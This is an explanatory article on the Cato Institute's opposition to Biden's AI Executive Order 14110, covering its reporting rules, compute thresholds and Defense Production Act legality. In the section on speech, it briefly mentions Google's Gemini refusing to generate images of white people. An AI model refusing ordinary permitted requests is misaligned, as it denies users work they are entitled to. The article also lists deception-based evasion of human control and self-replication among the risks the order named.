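# The Cato Institute's Opposition to Biden's AI Executive Order 14110 and Its Support for Repeal

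## What did Executive Order 14110 require of AI developers?

Executive Order 14110 was a U.S. presidential order on artificial intelligence (AI) that President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. Among other things, it required the developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the federal government what they were building and how they had tested it. Analysts at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, D.C., objected to the order and favored its repeal. The main critic among them was Jennifer Huddleston, Cato's senior fellow in technology policy. According to her Cato Institute profile, *Jennifer Huddleston*, she researches emerging technology and law, especially how technology interacts with the "administrative state", the agencies that write and enforce rules under powers Congress has given them. The dispute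 is about presidential power at least as much as AI. Huddleston and her colleagues called the order executive overreach, while the Biden administration relied on a law Congress passed in 1950.

### Instructions to agencies

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. A president can use one to set priorities and deadlines for federal departments and to direct how they use the powers and money they already have. A president cannot use it to make a new law or to spend money that Congress has not provided. An order can put a duty on a private company only if the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president the power to do so. The next president can cancel the order with a signature.

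The order's wording reflects these limits. The definition of "agency" in the Executive Office of the President's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) excludes independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress placed at some distance from the president. Biden only "encouraged" those agencies to contribute to the order's work on AI risks in critical infrastructure. The Energy Department had to carry out its plan for testing AI models only "to the extent permitted by law and available appropriations".

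Most of the order consists of internal instructions of this sort. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely, including guidelines for red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it fail or do harm. The Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for financial institutions on cybersecurity risks specific to AI. The Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biological threats from the National Academies. By late January 2024, agencies reported that they had finished every task with a 90-day deadline, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). Nine agencies had submitted risk assessments for critical infrastructure, and the National Science Foundation had opened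 a pilot program to give researchers computing power and data.

These parts of the order did not require AI developers to do anything, though some could have led to requirements. Biden directed officials to work toward making security guidelines for critical infrastructure mandatory, by regulation or otherwise. He also told agencies that fund life-science research to require funding recipients to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a federal screening framework. Objections to these parts of the order mostly concern rules that agencies had not yet written.

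### Duties on companies

In Section 4.2, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from private companies within 90 days, citing the Defense Production Act (DPA) as his authority. The DPA is a 1950 law that lets the president direct, support and gather information from private industry for national defense. Whether it covers AI reporting is legally disputed. Presidents have used it routinely, as Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) noted. When COVID-19 struck, Trump used it to restrict exports of medical goods and to get manufacturers to make more of what was needed.

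The reporting requirement applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order used this term for a broadly capable AI model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, or evade human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards for users.

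According to the official text in the Federal Register (2023), these companies had to report on an ongoing basis:

- any current or planned training of such models, and the physical and digital security around the training process;
- who owned and who possessed the model weights, and how the company protected them (weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model);
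- the results of red-team tests, together with whatever the company had done to meet safety objectives.

Until NIST issued its guidance on red-teaming, the third item required companies to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could lower the barrier to biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

The order also required companies, individuals and other organizations to report any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, including its location and computing power. Such a cluster is a set of linked machines able to train these models.

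Section 4.2 required companies to report information, but not to get a license or approval. It set no safety standard that a model had to meet and gave Commerce no power to stop a release. In the first phase, a company that had run no red-team tests had no results to report. The wording for the later phase is less clear. It covered a model's performance in testing "based on guidance developed by NIST", which an official could have read as a duty to run the tests. Much of the information was sensitive because it would have been useful to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service.

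The same section also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, and to make their foreign resellers verify who those customers were. Biden invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for these rules, which gives the president economic powers in a declared national emergency. Arguments about the DPA therefore do not apply to the cloud provisions.

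### The thresholds in numbers

Nobody can be sure before training how dangerous a model will be, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. It counted operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered any computing cluster that was housed in a single data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

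These figures were provisional. Commerce was to define the conditions after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. The order did not limit how far Commerce could raise or lower the figures.

A standard rule of thumb gives a sense of the scale. The operations needed to train a language model come to roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens,

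where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. OLMo 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 5 trillion tokens:

6 × (13 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 operations.

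The Allen Institute used about one 256th of the computing power set as the general threshold, which was 10^26 operations. Reaching that threshold would take something like a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens. The biological threshold was much lower. Had the Allen Institute spent the same computing power on a model of DNA or protein sequences, it would have used almost four times the limit.

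A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would take about twelve days to perform the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable. At that speed, it could have trained OLMo 2 13B in 65 minutes. Real training runs fall well short of theoretical speed, so both would take longer. The order therefore covered the owners of machines that could produce a reportable model within weeks, whether or not they planned to.

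### How Commerce carried it out

On January 26, 2024, just before Commerce's 90-day deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, these models. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a law firm bulletin of the same date, reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the plan at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford. Three days later, the White House announced that agencies had used the DPA to "compel" developers to report information, especially safety test results.

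The survey was a single request, so the bureau proposed a rule on September 9, 2024, to make reporting regular. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) describes the rule as an extension of the bureau's long practice of surveying defense industries. The full proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), would have required a company to email the bureau each quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a qualifying cluster, or if it planned to do either within six months. The bureau would have replied with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. The bureau would have treated the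 answers as confidential.

The proposal kept the general threshold for models and left biological models to a separate survey. In the definition of a cluster, it raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some clusters, but dropped the requirement that the machines share one data center, which would include others.

The bureau expected the burden to be small. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below the threshold for models. It put the total work at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if all 15 had to report. If these estimates were right, the reporting itself would probably not have slowed these companies much in 2024.

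The order listed three subjects for developers' reports. The bureau's proposal described those subjects as what section 4.2 "mandates" and added a fourth, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, or to risks that raise national security concerns. It also provided that the bureau's questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics. The rule would have let the bureau ask a small number of companies nearly anything about their models, but Commerce had not made it final when Trump revoked the order.

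### The threshold in 2026

Developments since then have weakened the case for 10^26 as a dividing line. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to a Twitter clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). That matters for the comparison because Commerce's proposed definition of training also included the later stages, which the rule of thumb above leaves out. Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations.

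So if the interim threshold had stayed in force unchanged, most of the year's new Claude models would not have triggered a report. In 2024 nearly every model fell below the threshold because few developers had the computing power to reach it. By 2026 better algorithms got more out of each operation, so developers could build leading models without reaching it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a rule based on 10^26 alone can miss capable models. He added that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for rules on large developers since June 2026, although it expects the lower threshold to burden itself more than most of its competitors.

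Anthropic or its suppliers might still have had to report their computing clusters under the order, and a single training run above the threshold would have allowed the bureau to question the company. The Commerce Department could also have lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, or further, without a vote in Congress.

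## Why did Cato's analysts oppose the order?

Cato's analysts objected that the government was treating AI as dangerous before anyone had shown that it was, and that the president was deciding questions that belonged to Congress. They said little about where the order set its computing thresholds.

In the week Biden signed the order, Jack Solowey, a policy analyst at Cato's Center for Monetary and Financial Alternatives, acknowledged that it mostly called for reports, collaborations and strategic plans, but he worried about how financial regulators would respond. Biden had "encouraged" them to "consider" using their powers over AI, without giving them a way to confirm that AI created new risks or to weigh the benefits that would be lost if they intervened. Solowey thought they might take this as a call to "hurry up and regulate".

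Huddleston's objections were broader, and one predates the order. In PYMNTS's *Cato Institute* (2023), a July interview with the payments news site, she said she wanted any AI regulation to rest on "some kind of formal delegation and some guardrails from Congress". She made her fullest case on March 21, 2024, before a House Oversight subcommittee on cybersecurity and information technology. In the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), three of the four witnesses criticized the order: Huddleston, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, whom the Democrats had invited, defended it, as did Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat. The Republican chair, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, opened by calling Biden's use of the DPA "quite frankly,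 illegal".

### From light touch to precaution

In her written testimony, Huddleston (2024) argued that the order moved the United States from a light-touch approach, in which the government allows new technology by default and writes rules in response to demonstrated harms, to a precautionary one, in which developers must satisfy the government about risks before or while they build. Her model was the internet, which American policymakers of the 1990s presumed would stay free of regulation unless someone proved a need for it. She credited that choice with much of the country's lead over Europe.

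Huddleston also contrasted Biden's approach with those of his two predecessors. Trump's 2019 order on AI referred to reducing barriers to its use. Axios' *White House pushes light-touch regulation for AI* (2020) reported that his administration then warned agencies against over-regulation. She quoted the expectation in a 2016 Obama administration report that AI would contribute to economic growth and be a valuable tool for improving the world.

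The contrast with Trump is fair, but the one with Obama is weaker because the sentence she quoted continues with a condition: AI will bring these benefits "as long as" industry, civil society and government work together to, among other things, "manage its risks". Both documents also predate ChatGPT by years, so the comparison doesn't rule out that Biden changed the policy because the technology had changed.

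When Mace asked how the order would stifle innovation, Huddleston pointed to Europe's weaker record with internet companies but granted that "there are many other factors to that". Turner Lee offered 5G mobile networks as a counterexample, saying the United States had taken a hands-off approach and then had to catch up with China. She also expected the order to help companies by giving them more certainty about what the government wanted. Neither witness gave evidence that separated the effect of regulation from other differences between countries.

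Huddleston also argued that nobody can predict all the beneficial uses of a general-purpose technology, so a government that regulates against worst cases will block uses it never thought of. AI was already detecting credit card fraud, helping to fight wildfires and enabling stroke victims to speak again. This unpredictability is a good reason not to ban or license a technology early, but a poor reason to avoid collecting information, since officials who cannot foresee benefits cannot foresee harms either. International Policy Digest's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Will Actually Decrease Regulation in the Long Run* argues, against the hearing's critics, that a government with better information and more expertise would end up regulating less.

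Huddleston spoke of a "seek permission first approach" and told the subcommittee that developers would have to "submit to government-run red teaming". She overstated Section 4.2, which required companies to report the results of their own tests but did not require government approval. Her description of the order as a signal was better supported, because Biden had told dozens of agencies to look for AI problems within their reach, and some of that work could well have led to binding rules.

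Chilson added that the order's definition of AI was broad enough to cover formulas in complicated spreadsheets. Huddleston agreed that it could cover everyday tools such as automatic captions. The definition's breadth matters for the order's instructions to agencies, but not for its reporting requirement, which is much narrower.

### The cost to innovation

To show what was at stake, Huddleston cited estimates that AI could raise productivity by 1.5 percent a year and global GDP by $7 trillion over a decade. Her source was an article by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson in an International Monetary Fund magazine. They call the figures "optimistic forecasts" and attribute them to Goldman Sachs, but Huddleston left out both details in her testimony. In *Regulating AI*, the economist Jason Furman gives a range of 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. Over ten years, 1.5 percent a year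 compounds to about 16 percent, while Furman's range compounds to between 1 and 10 percent.

The larger problem is that these are estimates of what AI might add to the economy. Calculating the order's cost from them would require knowing what share of that gain the order would have prevented, and Huddleston gave no figure for that.

The direct cost looks small. Even at $500 an hour, the work Commerce expected from all reporting companies together would come to $2.5 million a year. Another Cato analyst, David Inserra (2024), warned in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* that AI regulation would keep new companies out and entrench existing ones. But the reporting requirements covered few companies, and a start-up too small to reach the thresholds had nothing to report. Inserra's point would apply better to rules that agencies might have written later for ordinary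 AI products.

The critics at the hearing were more concerned with indirect effects. Huddleston thought investors might avoid a technology that the government might not allow to develop fully. Chilson thought companies might deliberately keep their models below the reporting threshold, or move abroad. These effects are plausible, and a count of hours would not include them, but they are hard to detect. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models below the threshold of 10^26 operations after the order was no longer in force, so a model below the threshold does not prove that its developer was avoiding a report. The order also lasted less than 15 months, and the rule for regular reporting was never finished, so such effects had little time to build up. The claim that the order would stifle innovation was a forecast, and Huddleston's testimony did not include an estimate of the size of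 the effect.

### Test data and speech

Mace asked the whole panel whether Commerce could keep developers' secrets from China, given that hackers had broken into the commerce secretary's email the year before. Thierer and Chilson said no, and Turner Lee said yes. Huddleston said only that cybersecurity needed more discussion, "both in the government and beyond".

Mace asked whether people should trust the government as the ultimate arbiter of what counts as disinformation or social harm in AI systems. Huddleston said no and raised the First Amendment. Turner Lee said yes, provided that civil society and industry worked alongside the government. Huddleston's answer is the safer general principle, but nothing in Section 4.2 gave officials the power to rule on what was true. Four months earlier, Huddleston (2023) had made a similar argument to a Senate forum on AI and elections, without discussing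 the order. She said that society had learned to cope with deceptive photographs and would adapt again, and that warning labels on all AI-generated election material would tire readers without informing them.

Mace then asked whether developers should have to hand over all their test results and data, "even those concerning politics or religion". Huddleston called this "highly concerning", citing significant consequences for innovation, and later said it could also affect speech. Turner Lee replied that the critics were confusing surveillance with accountability for high-stakes uses.

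The order's text supported Turner Lee, since its list of safety tests did not mention politics or religion. But one item on the list, influence on "real or virtual events", was loosely worded, and the rule that Commerce proposed six months after the hearing would have let officials ask about other topics too. An official could have used that rule to ask how a model handled political subjects, which made Huddleston's worry about the power the order left open more reasonable.

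Inserra went further and argued that the order was already shaping speech through "normative pressure". He pointed out that Google cited the order as an authority in its research on Gemini, the model that had refused to generate images of white people. But the citation does not show that the order changed what Google built. Inserra himself blamed the refusals on Google's own choices, and Google had promised the White House in July 2023, three months before the order, to test its models for security risks and broader effects on society.

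### Acting ahead of Congress

Huddleston's other main objection was that Biden had acted on his own while Congress was still working on AI. Members had introduced numerous bills, and it seemed to her that almost every committee had held a hearing. In her view, he could not justify the order by citing an emergency or a lack of attention from Congress. She added that the executive branch rarely gives up a power once it has claimed it, so even people who liked the policy should worry that a president with different views might use the same power.

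Connolly answered that "this is not a serious Congress". By his count, it had passed 31 laws, half of which named post offices. None of the 28 AI bills Chilson had mentioned had become law, and Connolly doubted that any would. He argued that when one branch fails to act, it leaves a vacuum that the others are almost compelled to fill. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, replied that a slow Congress "does not give the President the right to legislate for us".

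Connolly was right about the facts. Even R Street Institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, a hostile analysis published the day the order was signed, considered comprehensive AI legislation unlikely in the near term. *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, from the think tank CSIS, also attributes the order to Congress's inability to agree. That inability explains why Biden acted, but it gave him no new authority. Pending bills did not reduce his existing authority either, so Huddleston's point about them does not show that the order was unlawful. The legal question is whether Congress had already granted the power in the DPA. Her point is stronger as an argument about legitimacy, because lasting rules for a whole industry should come from the body that voters elect to make them.

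Turner Lee (2024) disputed that the White House had rushed. In her written testimony, *How the White House Executive Order on AI ensures an effective governance*, she traced the work back to October 2022, when the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. NIST's framework for managing AI risks followed in January 2023, and seven leading companies made voluntary safety commitments that July. She called the order "preparation" rather than overreach. She also told Timmons that in a sense the American people had written it, but he doubted they had any idea what 10^26 meant.

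The history Turner Lee gave answers the charge of haste well, but it is less helpful on the question of authority because the blueprint, the framework and the commitments were all voluntary. People who help draft voluntary guidance have not agreed to compulsory reports. Turner Lee herself wanted Congress to legislate. When Mace asked whether the same use of the DPA could reach other emerging technologies, Huddleston and the other two critics said it could. Turner Lee did not deny this, but said Congress could solve the problem by setting limits.

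Huddleston gave no example of a power that the executive had kept, and the order itself is a poor example because Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Her claim still holds in a narrower form, because a revoked order can serve as a precedent for reading the DPA broadly, and a later president could rely on it for quite different ends. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics raised a similar concern about a new Trump order in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), warning that its voluntary review process could give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

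### What Huddleston wanted instead

Huddleston had proposed an alternative in a November 2023 Cato Institute article. She wanted policymakers to start by reviewing the rules that already apply to AI, looking both for gaps and for old rules that block useful products. Existing law covers much fraud and discrimination whether or not the offender used AI, and it punishes the person responsible rather than the tool. In heavily regulated fields such as health care and finance, she suggested "sandboxes", where companies can test products under relaxed rules. She favored teaching people about AI over regulating what it produces, and wanted clear limits on the government's own use of AI, for example in law enforcement.

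This program suits the harms she discussed, mainly fraud, discrimination and deepfakes, but does little about the dangers Section 4.2 addressed. Prosecuting someone who has already used a model to build a biological weapon comes too late, and officials would not learn from a review of existing rules which models could help build one. Inserra briefly addressed the point. He thought companies should certainly stop their models from giving instructions for bioweapons, but he did not explain how the government would know whether they had.

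Huddleston also wanted a federal law to prevent a patchwork of conflicting state laws, a proposal that The Regulatory Review's *Biden’s Artificial Intelligence Legacy* singled out. At least 25 states had considered AI legislation in 2023. She proposed that Congress selectively override state law, a power known as preemption. She compared this to states that stop cities from banning Airbnb rentals but let them enforce noise and trash rules. Under her proposal, states could not ban AI or regulate it broadly, but they would keep their traditional roles and decide how their own governments used it.

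The idea divided the hearing along unusual lines. Thierer and Turner Lee both warned of a patchwork of state laws, while Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked whether letting the states experiment would be better. By September 2025 Turner Lee was urging the House not to weaken state protections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Warned of Risks in Chilling State AI Regulation* (2025). Her two positions are compatible if she preferred a protective federal law but would rather have state laws than nothing.

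Congress considered but did not enact a much blunter version in 2025. According to Hung (2026), it would have stopped states from enforcing any law regulating AI for ten years, whether or not the law conflicted with a federal one, and would have added almost no federal oversight to replace those laws. Huddleston's selective version is closer to what Congress usually does. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress rarely preempts an entire policy area and tends to divide responsibility with the states. But her version also needs an act of Congress, and Connolly's complaint applies to it as much as to the bills he was describing. David McGarry's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* (2026) reported with approval that the White House was still asking Congress in March 2026 to override burdensome state AI laws.

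## Did the Defense Production Act allow the reporting requirement?

Huddleston testified to the House that Congress wrote the DPA to help presidents "meet a national security crisis", and that Biden was not responding to one. She said he used the act to make developers of high-risk AI products notify the government and submit to "government run" red-teaming. She accepted that Congress might one day create a similar regime, but argued that creating one by executive order fell "well beyond the typical uses of the DPA".

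She was right about notification but wrong about red-teaming, because companies would have tested their own models even on the strictest reading of Section 4.2. Chilson was more accurate when he wrote of "government-established" testing regimes.

The error matters because the DPA power that best fits Section 4.2 is a power to obtain information. That power extends to inspecting property, but it is much less clear whether it would also let officials take over a company's model and test it.

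Huddleston's phrase "typical uses" refers to past practice, but a president's unusual or unwise use of a law can still be legal. Her testimony did not discuss the DPA's section on gathering information, so she left open whether the act's text covered the reports.

### What the act allows

The original act of 1950 had seven titles. Congress dropped four of them in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three that remain:

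- Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Trump used it in 2020 to get ventilators from General Motors.
- Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of goods that national defense needs. The Biden administration used it to support munitions producers after Russia invaded Ukraine.
- Title VII contains general provisions, including the act's definitions and its power to gather information.

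That last power is in section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555), titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The president may obtain information from "any person", require reports, inspect property and take sworn testimony, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He may do so as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the act. The section also covers "industry studies", in which the government examines how well American industry could meet defense needs.

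Anyone who willfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. At the hearing, Timmons asked whether chief executives or board members could go to jail, and neither Thierer nor Turner Lee could tell him. The statute does not single out either group. Its penalties apply to any "person", which it defines to include corporations.

Section 705 also restricts the government. According to PolicyRisk's *Investigations; Records; Reports; Subpoenas; Right to Counsel* (2026), officials must first define the purpose of an inquiry and confirm that no agency already has adequate data. They may not disclose confidential answers unless the president decides secrecy would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks that rule faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to answer, according to FindLaw's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas;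 right to counsel* (2024). This protects companies against careless or politically motivated disclosure, but it does not protect their data from hackers.

The act is temporary, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times. It was due to expire on September 30, 2025, and it lapsed that October and November. Congress then revived it until January 30, 2026, and later extended it to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The latest extension, listed in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), runs to December 11, 2026. It was part of a stopgap funding bill that became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Trump administration was still using the act in October, to raise fuel production, according to CBS News's *Trump to use the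 Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

Section 705 outlasts most of the act, because the president keeps the power it grants for two years after the act expires. A lapse like the one in 2025 would therefore not have ended the reporting requirement by itself.

### The case against

In written testimony to the subcommittee, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) gave three reasons why the DPA could not support Section 4.2.

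Chilson thought the act was meant to spur defense production in emergencies, not to manage an industry on an "ongoing" basis. Section 4.2 neither gave government purchase orders priority nor paid for new capacity. The executive order cited the DPA only in general terms, and he considered section 705 its most likely basis. But he said officials mostly used that section for "industrial base assessments", which help them decide where to use their Title III powers.

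He next argued that the Constitution barred the president from using a general reference to an old statute to bypass a Congress that was already considering AI bills. Like Huddleston's point about pending bills, this argument adds little because it depends on whether the DPA had already granted the power.

Chilson's last reason was that the DPA is an emergency power and there was no emergency. AI had developed over decades, the United States led the field, and most of the harms named in the order, such as fraud and discrimination, were ordinary subjects for legislation. He argued that the DPA deals only with the danger that American industry cannot supply what national defense needs. The Biden administration was worried about how fast AI was advancing, so it could hardly claim that AI was in short supply.

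The point about shortages is good, but the claim about emergencies is weak, and so is Huddleston's similar claim about crises. The act's statement of policy covers defense needs "during peacetime" as well as in emergencies. In April 2026, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 to approve a bill that would restrict Title I orders to declared emergencies and disasters. The committee would not need to add that condition if the act already contained it. Section 705 does not require the president to declare an emergency either.

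Thierer (2024) argued that Biden had turned the DPA "on its head" by using a law meant to encourage production to curtail some kinds of innovation. Twenty state attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, had made much the same argument to Commerce Secretary Raimondo that February. In a passage Thierer quoted, they wrote that the order "is about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything". As Mace summarized their legal argument, the government may use the DPA to promote and prioritize production, but not to act as a gatekeeper for new technology.

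Critics overstate the contrast between a law that encourages production and an order that restricts it. A Title I order helps one customer by making others wait, and Title VII includes the president's power to block foreign takeovers of American companies, which doesn't encourage production. Section 4.2 also didn't limit what anyone could build. The critics' better argument is that Congress gave the president the power to gather information so that he could carry out the rest of the act, which is mostly about supply.

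Ashley Mehra, then a second-year student at Yale Law School, developed that argument in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. She conceded that the "broad language" of section 705 would give the president significant discretion to demand reports from AI developers. But she argued that he may use it only to enforce or administer the act, so the reports must serve "national defense" as the act defines it. The definition covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Mehra thought that concerns about ethical development, bias and the labeling of AI content fell too far outside it.

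She also noted that presidents had mostly used the act for tangible needs such as minerals, vaccines and protective equipment. She criticized presidents of both parties for going further, citing Trump's order to keep meat-processing plants open and Biden's use of the act for baby formula. AI was not in short supply, so she saw the reports as preparation for future regulation.

Chilson's case has two weaknesses. First, she took the aims she criticized from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle, not from Section 4.2. The sentence in Section 4.2 that invokes the DPA lists "the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure" among its aims, and both are within the act's terms. Chilson quoted part of that sentence but left those words out, as did the National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*. Second, she quoted the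 clause on industry studies but based her argument on the other clause, about enforcing and administering the act.

Mehra thought the DPA could lawfully support an AI order if the order had a concrete link to national defense capabilities, focused on specific and identifiable threats, and tied its measures to tangible defense needs. If Trump required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, she thought it reasonable to expect courts to defer to him. Her objection was therefore mainly to the reasons Biden gave and the breadth of what he asked for, not to compulsory disclosure itself. Biden could have met much of her objection by narrowing the reports and rewriting their justification.

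### The case for

The argument for the requirement starts with the breadth of section 705, which applies to "any person" and lets the president judge which reports are necessary or appropriate. Thomas Kimbrell and James Czerniawski, analysts with the Americans for Prosperity groups, complained in The Hill's *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn’t intelligent* that the order covered developers with no government contracts, but "any person" includes those developers.

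The clause on industry studies supports the reporting requirement even more strongly. The government cannot assess whether American industry can support the national defense without knowing what that industry can build. For AI, that means knowing who can train the most capable models, where the computing power is, and whether a foreign intelligence service could steal those models. The military also needs to know how these models fail before it relies on them. Commerce made this case in its September 2024 proposed rule, noting that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already using AI.

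The National Taxpayers Union saw an "incredibly limited provable nexus" between AI and national defense. It doubted that even the most advanced models could pose the dangers the order described, and noted that a $5 million prize for an AI that could match a gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad was still unclaimed. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The link to defense was also stronger than the union acknowledged in 2023, and it is hard to deny after the Pentagon threatened in 2026 to use the DPA against an AI company.

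The clause fits some reports better than others. The location and power of computing clusters are facts about industrial capacity, much like the number of shipyards. Reports on who held a model's weights and how well the company protected them also fit, because a stolen model could strengthen an adversary.

The requirement to report red-team results is harder to justify under the act. Testing whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon reveals a danger to the public, but shows little about whether industry can supply the armed forces. The government would have to rely on "homeland security" in the act's definition, or argue that officials must know a model's dangerous abilities before defense agencies depend on it. Both arguments are reasonable, but a skeptical judge could reject them.

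Some support for a broad reading of the act comes from people who weren't defending Biden's order. In *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, which is about the act's use for energy, Berkeley law professor Dan Farber (2026) observed that the act seems to contemplate "fairly heavy-handed economic control by the government". Mehra's concession about section 705 is more directly relevant, since she made it while arguing that the order was unlawful. But neither endorsed the reporting requirement, and the most detailed defense of it came from Commerce, which had an interest in finding it lawful.

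At the hearing, Turner Lee said Biden had used the DPA to give the country "some push" so that it would not fall behind China. That policy reason did not address the critics' point about legal authority.

The text of section 705 probably covered most of what Section 4.2 demanded. It most clearly supported a survey with defined questions. It least clearly supported anything that would have compelled companies to run new tests, because a power to obtain information does not obviously include the power to make someone create it. Commerce's proposed rule also stretched section 705 by letting officials ask about topics beyond those listed, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement to define an inquiry's purpose in advance.

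### Earlier demands for information

Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked Thierer and Chilson whether anyone had used the DPA to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production. Thierer replied, "Not that I am aware of," according to the House Oversight Committee transcript. Chilson said he had heard of a request under Biden's order but knew of no earlier one.

Chilson's own written testimony pointed to earlier uses of the act to collect information from companies. It described industrial base assessments, which officials carry out by sending companies questionnaires. The Conference Board, a business research group, lists the power to direct such assessments among the powers in Title VII. In 2009, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security included the text of section 705, headed *Investigations; Records; Reports; Subpoenas; Right to Counsel*, with a request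 for permission to collect information.

The Obama administration provides a closer precedent. According to the conservative magazine The New American, Obama used the DPA to make telecommunications companies give the Commerce Department detailed information about their foreign-made hardware and software. His administration said it was doing this to fight Chinese cyberespionage. The magazine presents this as an abuse of the act, but it is evidence that a president had already used the DPA to collect information about a security risk, not to address a shortage of goods.

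Biden's requirement still differed from the usual Commerce survey, which studies an industry's capacity and supply problems. In November 2026, for example, Commerce and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on what was holding back additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America. Section 4.2 required companies to report on an ongoing basis about dangers that a product might pose to the public.

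Requiring answers to questions was an established use of the act, but requiring continuing reports on the safety of a commercial product was new, or nearly so. Huddleston's claim about typical uses is fair if she meant priority orders and subsidies, which are much better known. Biden's use of section 705 was a moderate extension of the government's other uses of it.

"Typical" is also a loose standard for this law. Gerald Ford used the DPA to speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and Jimmy Carter used it to fund research into synthetic fuels. Colin Grabow, a Cato analyst, has described it as a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" under both parties. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, treats this expansion as a problem. Even if he is right, the expansion makes it hard to call Biden's order an outlier. Congress is partly responsible. The Congressional Research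 Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* notes that Congress has repeatedly broadened the act's definition of national defense, adding energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after September 11, 2001.

### The courts, and whether it was wise

No court ruled on the reporting requirement before Trump revoked the order. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation announced a lawsuit over Biden's "AI overreach" in January 2024, but it produced no decision on whether the DPA covered the reports. Mehra still described judicial review as a possibility in the month of the repeal. Mace was giving her own legal opinion when she called the order illegal, and the attorneys general shared that opinion.

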